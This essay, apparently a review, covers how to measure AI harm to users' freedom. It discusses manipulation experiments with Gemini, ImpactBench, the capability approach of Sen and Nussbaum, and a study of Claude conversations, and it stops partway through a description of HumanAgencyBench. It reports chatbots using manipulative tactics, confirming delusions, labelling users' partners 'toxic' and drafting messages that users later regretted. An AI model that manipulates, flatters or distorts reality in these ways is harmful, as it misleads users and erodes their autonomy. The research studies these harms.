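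*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *process harm* from *outcome harm*. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it is an attempt to get around a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it mainly targets outcome harm.

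Nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, how to divide money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions also required particular manipulative tactics, while another prohibited deception. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment.

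Another language model checked Gemini's replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. But both versions were more persuasive than the cards on public policy, with no significant difference between them. The instruction to manipulate did make some difference on other topics, strengthening more people's existing views about the funds and reversing more people's preferences between the supplements.

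Some manipulative cues predicted more belief change, and others predicted less. People were more likely to move towards the model's position when it had disparaged some other group or made them doubt their surroundings, and less likely when it had appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. The model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the resistance.

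The link between cues and changed beliefs is therefore too weak for testers to look for a pattern in the outputs instead of studying people, a shortcut that Ibrahim and colleagues allow. Testers who care about process harm can still count cues, because they consider each attempt bad whether or not it works.

The experiments also measured outcome harm only indirectly. Akbulut and colleagues use changed beliefs as a proxy because deliberately causing real harm would be unethical. But someone may change her mind because the chatbot gave her a good argument, and nobody could lose their savings in a fund the researchers had invented.

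### A benchmark of impact with no people in it

One way to avoid the cost of human trials is to simulate the humans. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They collected 809 measures of good and bad behaviour from 26 benchmarks, covering people's psychological, physical and social lives. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer counts as good chatbot behaviour, while just doing the homework counts as bad.

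The study tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. Language models played the teenage and adult users, and another language model judged the results. The tested models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that measured it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that measured that. Human experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched the automatic judge's in 83.3% of cases.

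The conversations last six turns because some harms don't show up in a single reply. Offering once to write a student's essay may be harmless, but offering every week could stop her learning to write. Six turns are better than one for finding such patterns, but they still cover only a very short relationship.

Despite its name, ImpactBench measures chatbot outputs that other research or expert judgment connects with outcomes for people, rather than the outcomes themselves. No real person's learning, health or friendships changed in any of the 48,540 conversations. The score of 53.1% doesn't mean that chatbots harm 47% of their users, partly because many of the scenarios pressure the model to misbehave. The connection with outcomes makes the benchmark more relevant than a medical exam to how chatbots affect people, but how much a low score should worry us depends on how strong that connection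 is.

Simulated users may also be a poor guide to how real people behave. Bean's simulated patients did much better than real ones. In the Google study, Gemini produced manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with human ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly had experts rate how realistic their simulated users were, but a conversation can look realistic without showing what real people would do next.

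### Chatbots that adapt to one person

Even a trial with real people usually gives them all a fresh copy of the same system. Many chatbots now remember past conversations and adjust to each user. After six months, two people may be talking to systems that behave quite differently, and a test on a new account doesn't measure how either one behaves.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that testing should continue while people use the system. According to Cha, existing audits often rest on three assumptions: that testers can specify harms in advance, that members of a demographic group experience them in the same way, and that the harms stay the same over time. All three can fail for personalised systems. For example, someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of dishes from her own culture but later feel that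 it is stereotyping her, even if the suggestions haven't changed.

Cha argues that relying on a chatbot to learn what bothers each user would put most of the work on the people it already serves badly. If a chatbot's defaults suit the majority, a member of a minority has to read more bad replies, correct more of them, and perhaps reveal more about herself to make the corrections last. She may do all this without any assurance that the chatbot will change. Cha proposes letting users flag harmful moments during a conversation, explain them if they want to, and adopt or reject descriptions that other users have written. Taking part would be voluntary, and nobody's safety should depend on it.

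The case for continued testing is strong, because nobody can examine six months of adaptation before it has happened. But Cha offers an argument and design ideas, and does not test whether flagging reduces harm. The proposal also covers only harms that users notice and feel bad about. A user whose chatbot has gradually talked him into a delusion is unlikely to flag the messages he found most convincing. To detect that harm, an auditor would have to look at the conversations, which raises privacy problems, or at what is happening in the rest of his life.

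### Slow harms and single cases

In an Oxford Internet Institute press release about Bean's trial, one of the researchers compared testing AI with real users to clinical trials for new medicines. The comparison is good, except that a medicine stays the same while researchers study it. Bean's results appeared almost sixteen months after the last participant finished, and by then people were using different models. In a ten-year study of whether chatbots weaken people's skills, the models would change many times.

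Some researchers are following people for longer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which real patients were randomly assigned access to a medical chatbot in June 2025. The researchers used medical records, including some from October to December, to track prescriptions and later visits. They also anticipated that a patient's conversation with the chatbot could change the doctor's habits. Of the 179 doctors, 62 saw no patients with access, so their roughly 6,000 visits provide a comparison that the chatbot shouldn't have affected.

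Comparing users with non-users gets harder as a technology spreads. If almost everyone uses chatbots, the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways. And if a whole profession stops practising a skill, people who avoid AI may lose it too, because nobody around them teaches it any more. A trial comparing the two groups would then find no difference, even though both were worse off than they would have been without the technology.

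We also learn little about individuals from trials. Of the patients who die after taking treatment 2, half would have recovered without it, but nobody can tell which ones. Similarly, a trial might show that a chatbot raises the rate of some crisis among its users from 10 in a thousand to 12. That would be strong evidence that the chatbot does harm, but it wouldn't show whether a particular user was one of the two extra cases. His conversations might help if they show the chatbot urging him on, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

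Ethics also limits the evidence. Researchers can't assign people to a chatbot they expect to feed delusions, so they study pretend patients and invented funds. They can also randomly assign people to a service that might well help them, or compare the usual version of a chatbot with one they hope is safer. This lets them learn about many harms without setting out to cause any. But researchers often exclude the people most at risk, so a reassuring average may come from a study that included nobody like them.

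### Why not just ask people?

Researchers can easily ask people whether a chatbot helped them, and people know things about their own lives that no tester could find out. But they can feel helped when they weren't. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that help people prepare for a medical appointment. Its 802 participants rated the conversations, as did clinicians, and the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. The clinicians weren't necessarily more accurate, because a patient may notice that the chatbot gave her the confidence to raise an embarrassing symptom, while a clinician may notice that it missed an important question.

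People can also be satisfied with a bad situation. The nine claimants who now need a relative to deal with the chatbot still get their benefits. If the office surveys one of them, she may sincerely say that she is happy with the service, because the money arrives and her niece is kind about helping. Perhaps she has stopped expecting to manage her own affairs and now wants only what is available, which philosophers call an *adaptive preference*. Judging by her bank balance and her survey answers, nothing would seem wrong.

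## What do Sen and Nussbaum mean by real freedom, and when does AI reduce it?

The claimant whose niece now deals with the benefits office gets the same money as before and says she is happy. To find out whether she has lost anything, Sen and Nussbaum would ask what she can still do. They use the word *functioning* for something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished, voting or claiming a benefit. A *capability* is a functioning she could achieve if she chose to. Her *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, and this set is what they mean by real freedom. A legal right to vote doesn't give someone this freedom if the only polling station is up a flight of stairs she can't climb.

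### Fasting and starving

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes two equally undernourished people, one too poor to buy food and the other fasting for religious reasons. Their functioning is the same as far as food goes, but only the one fasting could choose to eat. In *Functionings and Capabilities*, Basu and López-Calva (2002) give a milder example of someone who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge how well his life is going, we need to know whether he preferred Poland, couldn't afford the trip or failed to get a visa.

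Burchardt's study of disabled people in Britain, *Incomes, Functionings and Capabilities* (2005), finds three reasons in Sen's work for caring about freedom as well as functioning. Losing freedom can make people miserable, as it does in prison. Some people value making their own choices. And having alternatives may be worth something even to a person who doesn't care about choosing. Burchardt points out that only the last reason strictly requires looking at capabilities, because misery would show up among a person's functionings anyway, and "choosing for oneself" could be counted as a functioning.

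Sen allows for something like this when he suggests describing functionings in a "refined" way, so that fasting means going hungry when food is available. The benefits office could likewise record "was paid" and "was paid through a relative, having no other way to claim" as different outcomes. But the office would have to find out how else each person could have claimed, so in practice it would still be examining capabilities.

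### What a bicycle is worth

The standard example in this literature is a bicycle. A bicycle is a resource, and getting to work quickly is a functioning. Two people with identical bicycles may not be able to travel equally far, for instance if one has a disability. A *conversion factor* is a condition that affects how well someone can turn a resource into a functioning.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, sort these factors into three kinds. Personal factors include physical traits and the ability to read. Social factors include discrimination and ideas about what women should do. Environmental factors include climate and location. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but it may be nearly useless in a desert. Sen's list, as Burchardt reports it, also includes how a household shares what it has. For example,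 a family may own a laptop that only the son can use.

Basu and López-Calva set out a formal statement that Sen published in 1985. The capability set of a person *i* is:

Q_i = { b_i | b_i = f_i(c(x_i)), for some f_i ∈ F_i and some x_i ∈ X_i }

The symbols mean:

- *x_i* is a bundle of goods, such as a bicycle and a raincoat.
- *X_i* is the set of all the bundles the person could have. Sen calls these her entitlements.
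- *c* converts goods into their useful characteristics. For a bicycle, these might be speed and the need to pedal.
- *f_i* is one way in which the person could use those characteristics.
- *F_i* is the set of all the ways of using them that are open to her.
- *b_i* is the resulting combination of functionings, such as getting to work and staying fit.
- *Q_i* is the set of all the combinations she could reach.

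Suppose Maya and Ruth can each afford either a bicycle or a bus pass, so *X* is the same for both. Maya can cycle to work and get some exercise, or take the bus and read on the way. Ruth uses a wheelchair and the local buses have no ramps, so neither purchase would get her to work. If the bus company fits ramps, "gets to work and reads on the way" enters Ruth's capability set, although her income and body haven't changed. The formula has no separate symbol for a person's surroundings, so we can count the ramp either as a new way for Ruth to use her pass, which enlarges *F*, or as a better feature of the bus ride, which changes *c*.

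Each *b_i* is a combination, which matters because people can often have either of two things but not both. A woman who could take a job or care for her father, but not both, has less freedom than a list of her separate options would suggest.

### Why not measure resources or satisfaction?

Resources are easier to count than capabilities, but people need different amounts of them. Sen imagines two poor people. The first earns and eats more than the second but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks the first person obviously doesn't have the higher standard of living.

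The same argument applies to broader lists of resources. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", which include basic liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. Sen objects that these are still means to a good life. A disabled person could have as many primary goods as her neighbour but still be unable to leave the house.

Measuring satisfaction avoids this problem because it concerns what resources do for people, but it can direct help to the wrong person. Basu and López-Calva explain Sen's example of two people, a disabled man who badly needs money and a woman who is a "pleasure machine" and gets great enjoyment from every dollar. Maximising total satisfaction would mean giving her more of the money. Aiming for equal satisfaction doesn't reliably help the man either, since he may be naturally cheerful and already as satisfied as everyone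 else.

The central argument against using satisfaction to measure well-being is that people adapt to deprivation. According to Sen, people in desperate circumstances often "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people take for granted. If they want very little, they can get everything they want and still be badly off. Because of these adaptive preferences, a satisfaction score can rise either because someone's life has improved or because she has given up hoping for more.

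The best-known evidence comes from a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to seminar notes from Pomona College, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. A student in the seminar objected that the women may have had other priorities. The general deprivation of widows also doesn't prove that these widows misjudged their health, so it would help to know what doctors found when they examined them.

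The logical point holds even if the survey proves less than people have thought. But contentment isn't always a sign of damage. Someone who loses the use of her legs and discovers that she loves painting may have adapted wisely. Sen's standard is what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection". This suggests asking the claimant with the helpful niece what she would want if she could claim alone again and nobody would be offended. Sen also accepts that happiness is valuable, and objects only to treating it as the whole of a good life.

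### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Everyone has countless capabilities, many of them trivial and some bad. Ratti and Graves mention the capability to become a hitman, which governments have no need to protect. We therefore need a way to decide which capabilities should count.

Nussbaum gives a list of ten "central" capabilities:

1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
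3. bodily integrity, including safety from assault
4. using the senses, imagination and thought
5. emotional attachment
6. practical reason, which means forming and reflecting on a plan for one's own life
7. affiliation, which includes living with others and being able to do so without humiliation
8. living with concern for animals and nature
9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

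Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold level of all ten central capabilities, so a government can't make up for denying people political rights by feeding them well.

Sen has declined to give a list of this kind, for two reasons that Robeyns explains in *Critiques and Debates*. He thinks the right selection depends on its purpose, since a study of famine and a study of office work need different lists. He also thinks the people a policy affects should help decide what counts, through public discussion. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, consider public discussion so important to Sen that they reject the usual reading, on which he merely replaces utility with capability as the quantity to add up.

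Robeyns shows that part of the disagreement comes from confusing the general capability approach with its applications. No single list of capabilities could suit every use of the approach, but each application still has to select some. The harder disagreement is over who selects them. Developers may pick the capabilities that their product happens to expand. If the affected people choose instead, adaptive preferences can again shape the list, because claimants who no longer expect to manage their own affairs may not ask for that capability to be included.

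A philosopher's list partly avoids both dangers, but Nussbaum's is very general. The Pomona notes suggest that it may be so easy to agree with because its wording is open. Reasonable people could accept all ten items and still disagree about whether "control over one's environment" includes claiming a benefit without help. Ratti and Graves point out that it is also unclear where her thresholds lie.

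### Disability as a smaller capability set

Burchardt argues that the capability approach and the social model of disability complement each other. Both focus on what a person can do in her surroundings rather than on what she has, such as an income or an impairment. In capability terms, an impairment lowers the rate at which someone can convert income into functionings, and disability is "a restricted capability set".

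The conversion rate also depends on other people, so this is not a return to the medical model. Burchardt recounts a 1985 study by Groce of a community where unusually many people were born deaf. Most of the hearing residents learned sign language, and deaf people held positions of authority in politics and business. They could hear no better than deaf people elsewhere, but they could do far more because their neighbours could talk to them.

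Combining the two theories can also account for impairments that hurt people no matter what society does. Being free of pain is a functioning, so we can say that someone in constant pain has a smaller capability set than her neighbours without blaming society for it.

In *The Capability Approach and Disability*, Mitra distinguishes disability at the level of capability from actual disability, which is at the level of functioning. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair can't get into any restaurant in his town, but always prefers to eat at home. He would spend his evenings the same way if every restaurant had a ramp, so his disability exists only at the level of capability, and a study of how he spends his evenings would find nothing wrong.

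Mitra traces disability to personal characteristics, resources and environment. Some of the twelve claimants in the benefits office example can't use the chatbot because of all three. They have poor sight, they can't afford software that reads the screen aloud, and the office has closed its telephone line. Changing any one of these might let them claim alone again.

### AI as a resource

An AI system can be a resource, like a bicycle, and some people will convert it into more real freedom than others. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, some people didn't tell the chatbot about relevant symptoms. Knowing which symptoms matter is a personal conversion factor, and a chatbot that asks good questions partly makes up for a user's lack of that knowledge.

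Ratti and Graves want developers to ask which conversion factors their users must already have to benefit. They discuss an American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. Past spending is a reasonable guide to need among people who can easily see a doctor, but people who can't may spend little even if they are very ill. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, although it predicted spending accurately for both groups. Its designers had, in effect, assumed that everyone had the same access to care.

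They also imagine a company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose who should get them. The assumptions can enter at almost every stage:

- The company may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which excludes people without secure housing.
- Engineers may prefer clean electronic records to scanned ones full of gaps, but the scanned records may come from poorer areas.
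- A missing blood test could mean that a patient ignored her doctor's advice, had no transport to the clinic, or was carefully testing herself at home. A system that treats all three alike will misjudge some of them.

Because the company is imaginary, the example can't show how many people such mistakes exclude. It does give an auditor specific things to check, but the auditor would have to know a good deal about patients' lives, since the records don't show who owns a freezer.

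Even a good selection system wouldn't guarantee better health, because adults decide for themselves what to eat. A patient who gets a suitable meal but eats pizza instead has gained a capability without using it. Ratti and Graves therefore want the company to consider what they call health agency, a person's ability to pursue health goals that she values.

### AI as a conversion factor

Ratti and Graves also describe AI tools as "bottlenecks for our functionings", because the tools come between people and what they are trying to do. We can go further and treat an AI system as a conversion factor itself, something that changes what people can get from resources they already have, including people who never use the system.

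Suppose a man took two years off work to care for his mother. Some managers used to interview him, but the same CV is now rejected by any employer whose software screens out people with gaps in their work history. He loses an opportunity if one employer uses the software, but if every employer in his trade buys it, he may lose the capability to work in that trade, even if no single employer's decision looks very serious.

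In Sen's formula, the software removes ways of using the CV from *F*. Other systems affect *X*, the goods a person could have, as when a bank's software refuses her a loan.

AI can also reduce someone's freedom by increasing the resources she needs to do the same things. Sen draws on Adam Smith's view that people need different goods in different societies to appear in public without shame. In Smith's time, a labourer in much of Europe needed a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks had lived comfortably without linen. If most job applicants have a chatbot polish their letters, an applicant may need one too to look as competent as she did before.

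A conversion factor can also help people. Speech-to-text software can do for a deaf employee some of what neighbours who signed did in the community Groce described. It lets her take part in meetings that she could previously only attend.

Before the benefits chatbot replaced the telephone line, each of the twelve claimants could both get her money and keep her finances private from her family. Now she has to give up one of the two. She could already have asked a relative for help when the line was open, so we know her capability set has shrunk without having to decide how much privacy is worth. Sen calls this kind of comparison *dominance*, in which one life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. Dominance can't be used to judge whether the office was right to bring in the chatbot, since other claimants gained.

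Of the twelve claimants, the nine with a dependable relative have lost less than the three who went unpaid. Similarly, Basu and López-Calva describe a way of measuring illiteracy that treats an illiterate person as only partly deprived if someone else in the household can read.

### Who decides what people should be able to do?

The claimant may have lost something even if she is happy to leave everything to her niece. Sen distinguishes satisfaction from judgment, since a person can still value something she has learnt to be happy without. So it isn't necessarily paternalistic for an official to look past the claimant's contentment. The official overrides her only if she herself judges, on reflection, that she is no worse off.

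Another reply is that capabilities are options. Reopening the telephone line wouldn't force anyone to use it, so the office could protect her freedom without interfering with her life. According to the Pomona notes, the drawback is that people whose wants have been shaped by deprivation may leave the new options unused, and offering still more won't help. Burchardt finds this position rather peculiar, because the state ignores people's preferences when it decides which functionings matter and then defers to them completely when they choose.

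The position seems more sensible given that officials can't easily tell whose preferences are adaptive. An open telephone line helps claimants who want it without requiring the rest to use it. But it costs money that claimants might prefer the office to spend on faster payments. The charge of paternalism is strongest there, and Sen probably has the best answer, which is to ask the claimants what they prefer.

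### Can an extra option leave someone worse off?

Sen argues that a person's freedom depends partly on how she ranks her options, not just on how many she has. Fifty gambling apps on a phone, for example, do not make its owner much freer just because there are many of them. Suppose a person prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. A choice between *x* and *z* is then better than a choice between *y* and *z*, although both contain two options. Sen adds that having only *x* is, in an important sense, better than having only *y*, because she would have chosen *x* over *y*.

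This doesn't fully answer the objection, since adding an option can also do damage. In Basu and López-Calva's model, a change in a person's goods can expand her capability set while lowering the highest utility she can reach. This is possible because her utility depends on the goods themselves as well as on what she does with them.

An AI assistant that lets an employee answer difficult emails at midnight might have this effect. She can still do everything she could before, and can now also work at midnight, but she may dislike carrying the assistant around with her. Once her manager expects midnight replies, she does lose an option, because she can no longer both ignore her email and stay in good standing at work. We can see this loss by looking at combinations of functionings, but not by counting new features.

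Defenders of the theory could abuse this reply by insisting that every harmful option secretly removes another one. The reply is convincing only when they can say which combination the person can no longer choose. If they can't, it is more honest to admit that the person has become freer but less happy.

### Insults and secret readers

Some wrongs don't seem to remove any options. Suppose a chatbot calls a user stupid, and he shrugs and closes the window. He can still do everything he could do before. Repeated insults might make him too ashamed to ask for help. Nussbaum's list also includes being able to live without humiliation, but it's implausible that one insult from a machine took that ability away.

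Suppose an employee of the chatbot's developer secretly reads a woman's conversations about her marriage and never tells anyone. This is a less clear case of a wrong without a loss of freedom, because she wanted to discuss her marriage in private and couldn't. She lacked that capability even though she believed she had it.

An insult can be wrong because it is disrespectful, whether or not it leaves anyone less free, so it seems better to accept that the theory doesn't cover everything. *Entitlements and Capabilities* (2021) treats capability as a way to assess how people's lives go, which leaves room for quite different views of what people owe each other. Robeyns similarly warns against calling everything important a capability. Her example is the natural environment, which people need in order to live but which isn't itself something they can do or be.

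### Freedoms that nobody misses

Sen asks us to imagine someone who can choose between four ways of life and picks the first. If the other three become unavailable, she goes on living just as before. Sen claims only that it is "not absurd" to think she has lost something.

The loss is easier to see in Burchardt's example of a disabled person who may not want to visit the leisure centre, vote at the polling station or read the council's leaflets. If stairs, a narrow door and small print would stop her if she tried, she is at a disadvantage compared with her neighbours, whether or not she minds. One reason to agree is that people's wants change. A claimant who has never needed the telephone line may need it when her sight begins to fail.

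This argument doesn't make every lost option important. When a company stops selling a brand of soap, few of us become less free in any way that matters. To distinguish such cases from the polling station, we have to judge which options are valuable, which brings back the dispute about lists.

Sen's formula can't by itself account for AI changing what a person wants. Suppose a young woman wants to go to university, and over several months a chatbot convinces her that she isn't clever enough. She could still apply and would still get in. Her capability set hasn't changed, because the formula has no symbol for what she wants. Burchardt distinguishes capability as *opportunity*, which takes people's preferences as given, from capability as *autonomy*, which also considers how they came to have them. The young woman has lost no opportunity, but she may have lost a good deal of autonomy. Whether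 she has depends on how the chatbot changed her mind, since an honest teacher might have led her to the same decision by showing her that she would enjoy an apprenticeship more.

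## Can a loss of real freedom be measured?

A benefits office can look up who received money last month but not who could have claimed it without help, because an unused option leaves no record. Social scientists who study poverty and disability faced this problem long before chatbots. They have mostly either compared people with others like them or asked people directly what they can do.

### What similar people manage to do

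The poverty researcher Seebohm Rowntree separated people whose income was too low for their basic needs, however carefully they spent it, from people who had enough money but still went without. Later British surveys asked people who lacked an item, such as a television, whether they wanted it and whether the price stopped them from having it. Burchardt objects that Rowntree ignored most constraints on spending apart from family size, and that the later surveys relied too much on people's own accounts. Someone who gave up on owning a television years ago may say she doesn't want one.

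Burchardt's method starts from the assumption that if someone similar to you in all relevant respects does something, you could do it too. She used a large British household survey from 1996–97. To study full-time work, she estimated each person's chance of having a full-time job from characteristics such as age, health, qualifications, children and region, and compared it with the average. She then checked whether people without full-time work said they wanted it. These are her results for disabled men who weren't working full time:

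| | Above-average chance of full-time work | Below-average chance |
|---|---|---|
| Want full-time work | 4% | 83% |
| Don't want it | 0% | 13% |

The 83% want full-time work and face known obstacles to getting it. The 4% probably face an obstacle that the survey didn't record, or have had bad luck. The 13% are the most interesting group because they face the same obstacles as the 83% but don't mind, so ordinary unemployment figures would leave them out. Among disabled women without full-time work, the figure equivalent to this 13% was 18%.

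The method can also find a difference between groups that behave alike. About a fifth of disabled people and a fifth of non-disabled people neither voted in the 1997 election nor were active in a party, union or similar organisation. But 50% of the inactive disabled people had a below-average chance of taking part, compared with 39% of the inactive non-disabled people.

The results depend heavily on which facts about a person count as outside her control. When Burchardt treated everything in her data as fixed, including where people lived and what qualifications they had, 3% of disabled men had an above-average chance of full-time work but weren't doing it. When she treated only age, sex, ethnicity, disability and parents' social class as fixed, the figure was 35%. The benefits office would also have to choose what to treat as fixed. It would find that the chatbot took away fewer people's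 freedom to claim alone if it assumed that people who had never used a computer could take a course.

A low chance of working full time also doesn't mean that someone can't. About a fifth of the disabled men with a below-average chance of full-time work were doing it. Under Burchardt's starting assumption, this suggests that the others could have done it too. She accepts that her method measures how many obstacles people face, which is a matter of degree. It doesn't measure what they would have to give up, so a job that someone could hold only by ruining her health still counts as available to her.

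Comparing people with an average can also hide a loss that AI causes across a whole group. If recruitment software made it harder for every disabled man to find work, the average chance would fall too, and roughly as many men as before would be above it. To detect the loss, an analyst would need to compare the men's chances with the average from before the software arrived.

### Asking people what they can do

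Health economists have developed questionnaires that ask about capabilities directly. The best known, ICECAP-A, has only five items, each with four possible answers. According to *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression*, its designers used qualitative research in the UK to find out what people valued. The items are:

- stability, or feeling settled and secure
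- attachment, which covers love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being independent
- achievement, or being able to progress
- enjoyment

The items describe what people "can have" or are "able to be". The autonomy item came from people's wish to be their own person and not a liability to others, and the claimant who relies on her niece has lost something close to that independence.

People seem able to answer these questions fairly consistently. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* reports earlier studies that gave people the questionnaire twice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two sets of answers, the score was 0.72 in a British sample and 0.86 in a Danish one. In another British study, researchers made 97 predictions about how the answers of 418 people would relate to other facts about them, and 67 were correct. They did not correct for testing so many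 predictions at once, so some of the 67 may have been correct by chance.

*The validity and responsiveness of the ICECAP-A capability-well-being measure in women* found that more than 95% of a group of women with bladder symptoms completed the measure. Their scores correlated strongly with a standard health questionnaire, especially with its question on anxiety and depression. That's encouraging if ICECAP-A should reflect how illness limits people's lives, but less so if people who feel low give gloomier answers about everything, including what they are free to do. Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn (2019) reviewed research on the version for older people in *ICECAP-O, the current state of play*. They found that it generally behaved as expected and responded to changes in people's lives, but they also found some problems with whether its questions covered the right things.

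Five broad questions are unlikely to detect the effect of one chatbot. A claimant might lose the ability to make a claim without help and still describe herself as independent in most things, because she cooks, shops and sees her friends. OCAP-18, an eighteen-question survey that draws on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, covers more areas of life, but its questions are also general. An office could ask claimants whether they could make a claim tomorrow without anyone's help, but those who hadn't tried would be guessing.

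One way to find out whether someone could take an option she hasn't taken is to ask her to try it. The office could invite claimants to make a practice claim by themselves, before and after it closes the telephone line. An employer who worries that programmers are losing their skills could ask them to work for a day without an AI assistant. This method works for small, reversible things, although people may try harder when someone is watching. It shouldn't be used where the trial itself could do serious harm, such as having someone quit her job to see whether she could get another.

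### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether AI chatbots take power away from their users. It used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It did not use questionnaires or practice runs. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

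They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's real values are, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment in this sense. It looked for three kinds:

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe |
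|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life |

A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since "mild" and "moderate" count as agreement.

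Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The subject of the conversation mattered a great deal. These are the approximate shares with moderate or severe potential of any kind:

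| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 8% |
| Society and culture | 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an overall average would understate the risk to someone asking whether to leave her husband.

The potential for reality distortion came mostly from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed, and much less often from inventing facts. Some users suspected people were spying on them, and the assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In relationship conversations, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote messages that users appeared to send word for word.

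Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values in 0.018%. Some people who sent messages drafted by the assistant came back to say they regretted it and "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

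### Users approved

The study also used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users seemed to have made value judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their own values, and these conversations often included signs of regret.

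This is a problem for any developer who uses approval as evidence that an assistant leaves people in charge of their lives. But it doesn't prove that people like losing control, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a message to her landlord and gets a good one will probably be pleased, even if the conversation also contains something worrying.

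The researchers then tested a *preference model*, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer and then use to train an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. So that preference model did little to prevent disempowering replies, but it didn't reward them as much as the thumbs up might suggest.

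In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to talk about personal troubles.

### What would a measure of freedom have counted?

Sharma and colleagues write that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". They give the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write a public comment defending it. If the comment misstates her view, she is disempowered in their sense, even though she could have written a better one herself.

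A measure of real freedom would classify some cases very differently:

| Case | Sharma and colleagues | Real freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A busy user submits an AI-written comment that misstates her view | Disempowered | Little or no loss, since she could have written her own |
| A prisoner understands his situation and acts by his own values | Empowered within his situation | Very little freedom |
| A sailor forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS | Not disempowered | More freedom while GPS works, less if it fails |
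| Software rejects the CV of a man who has never used a chatbot | Outside the study | A loss |

Neither column is entirely right. Most people would want to know about the false comment, which a measure of freedom might ignore. But it would be odd to tell the prisoner only that he is empowered. The paper isn't entirely consistent here, since it later says that what matters is a person's "capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond".

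Dependence is the hardest case. One group of users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. The study records dependence as something that makes disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. A measure of freedom would mainly need to establish whether these people could get through the day without the assistant, and whether they could before they started using it. The same transcript could come from someone who used to manage alone and has lost a lot, or from someone who never could and for whom the assistant may have done what a ramp does for someone in a wheelchair.

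### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, start from a definition that does concern capacities. They define human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". But their benchmark tests assistants and not people. It scores six behaviours that they think support agency:

- **Ask Clarifying Questions.** The user leaves out crucial information, and the assistant should ask for it.
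- **Avoid Value Manipulation.** The user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than about money. The assistant should respect this and not steer the user towards the money.
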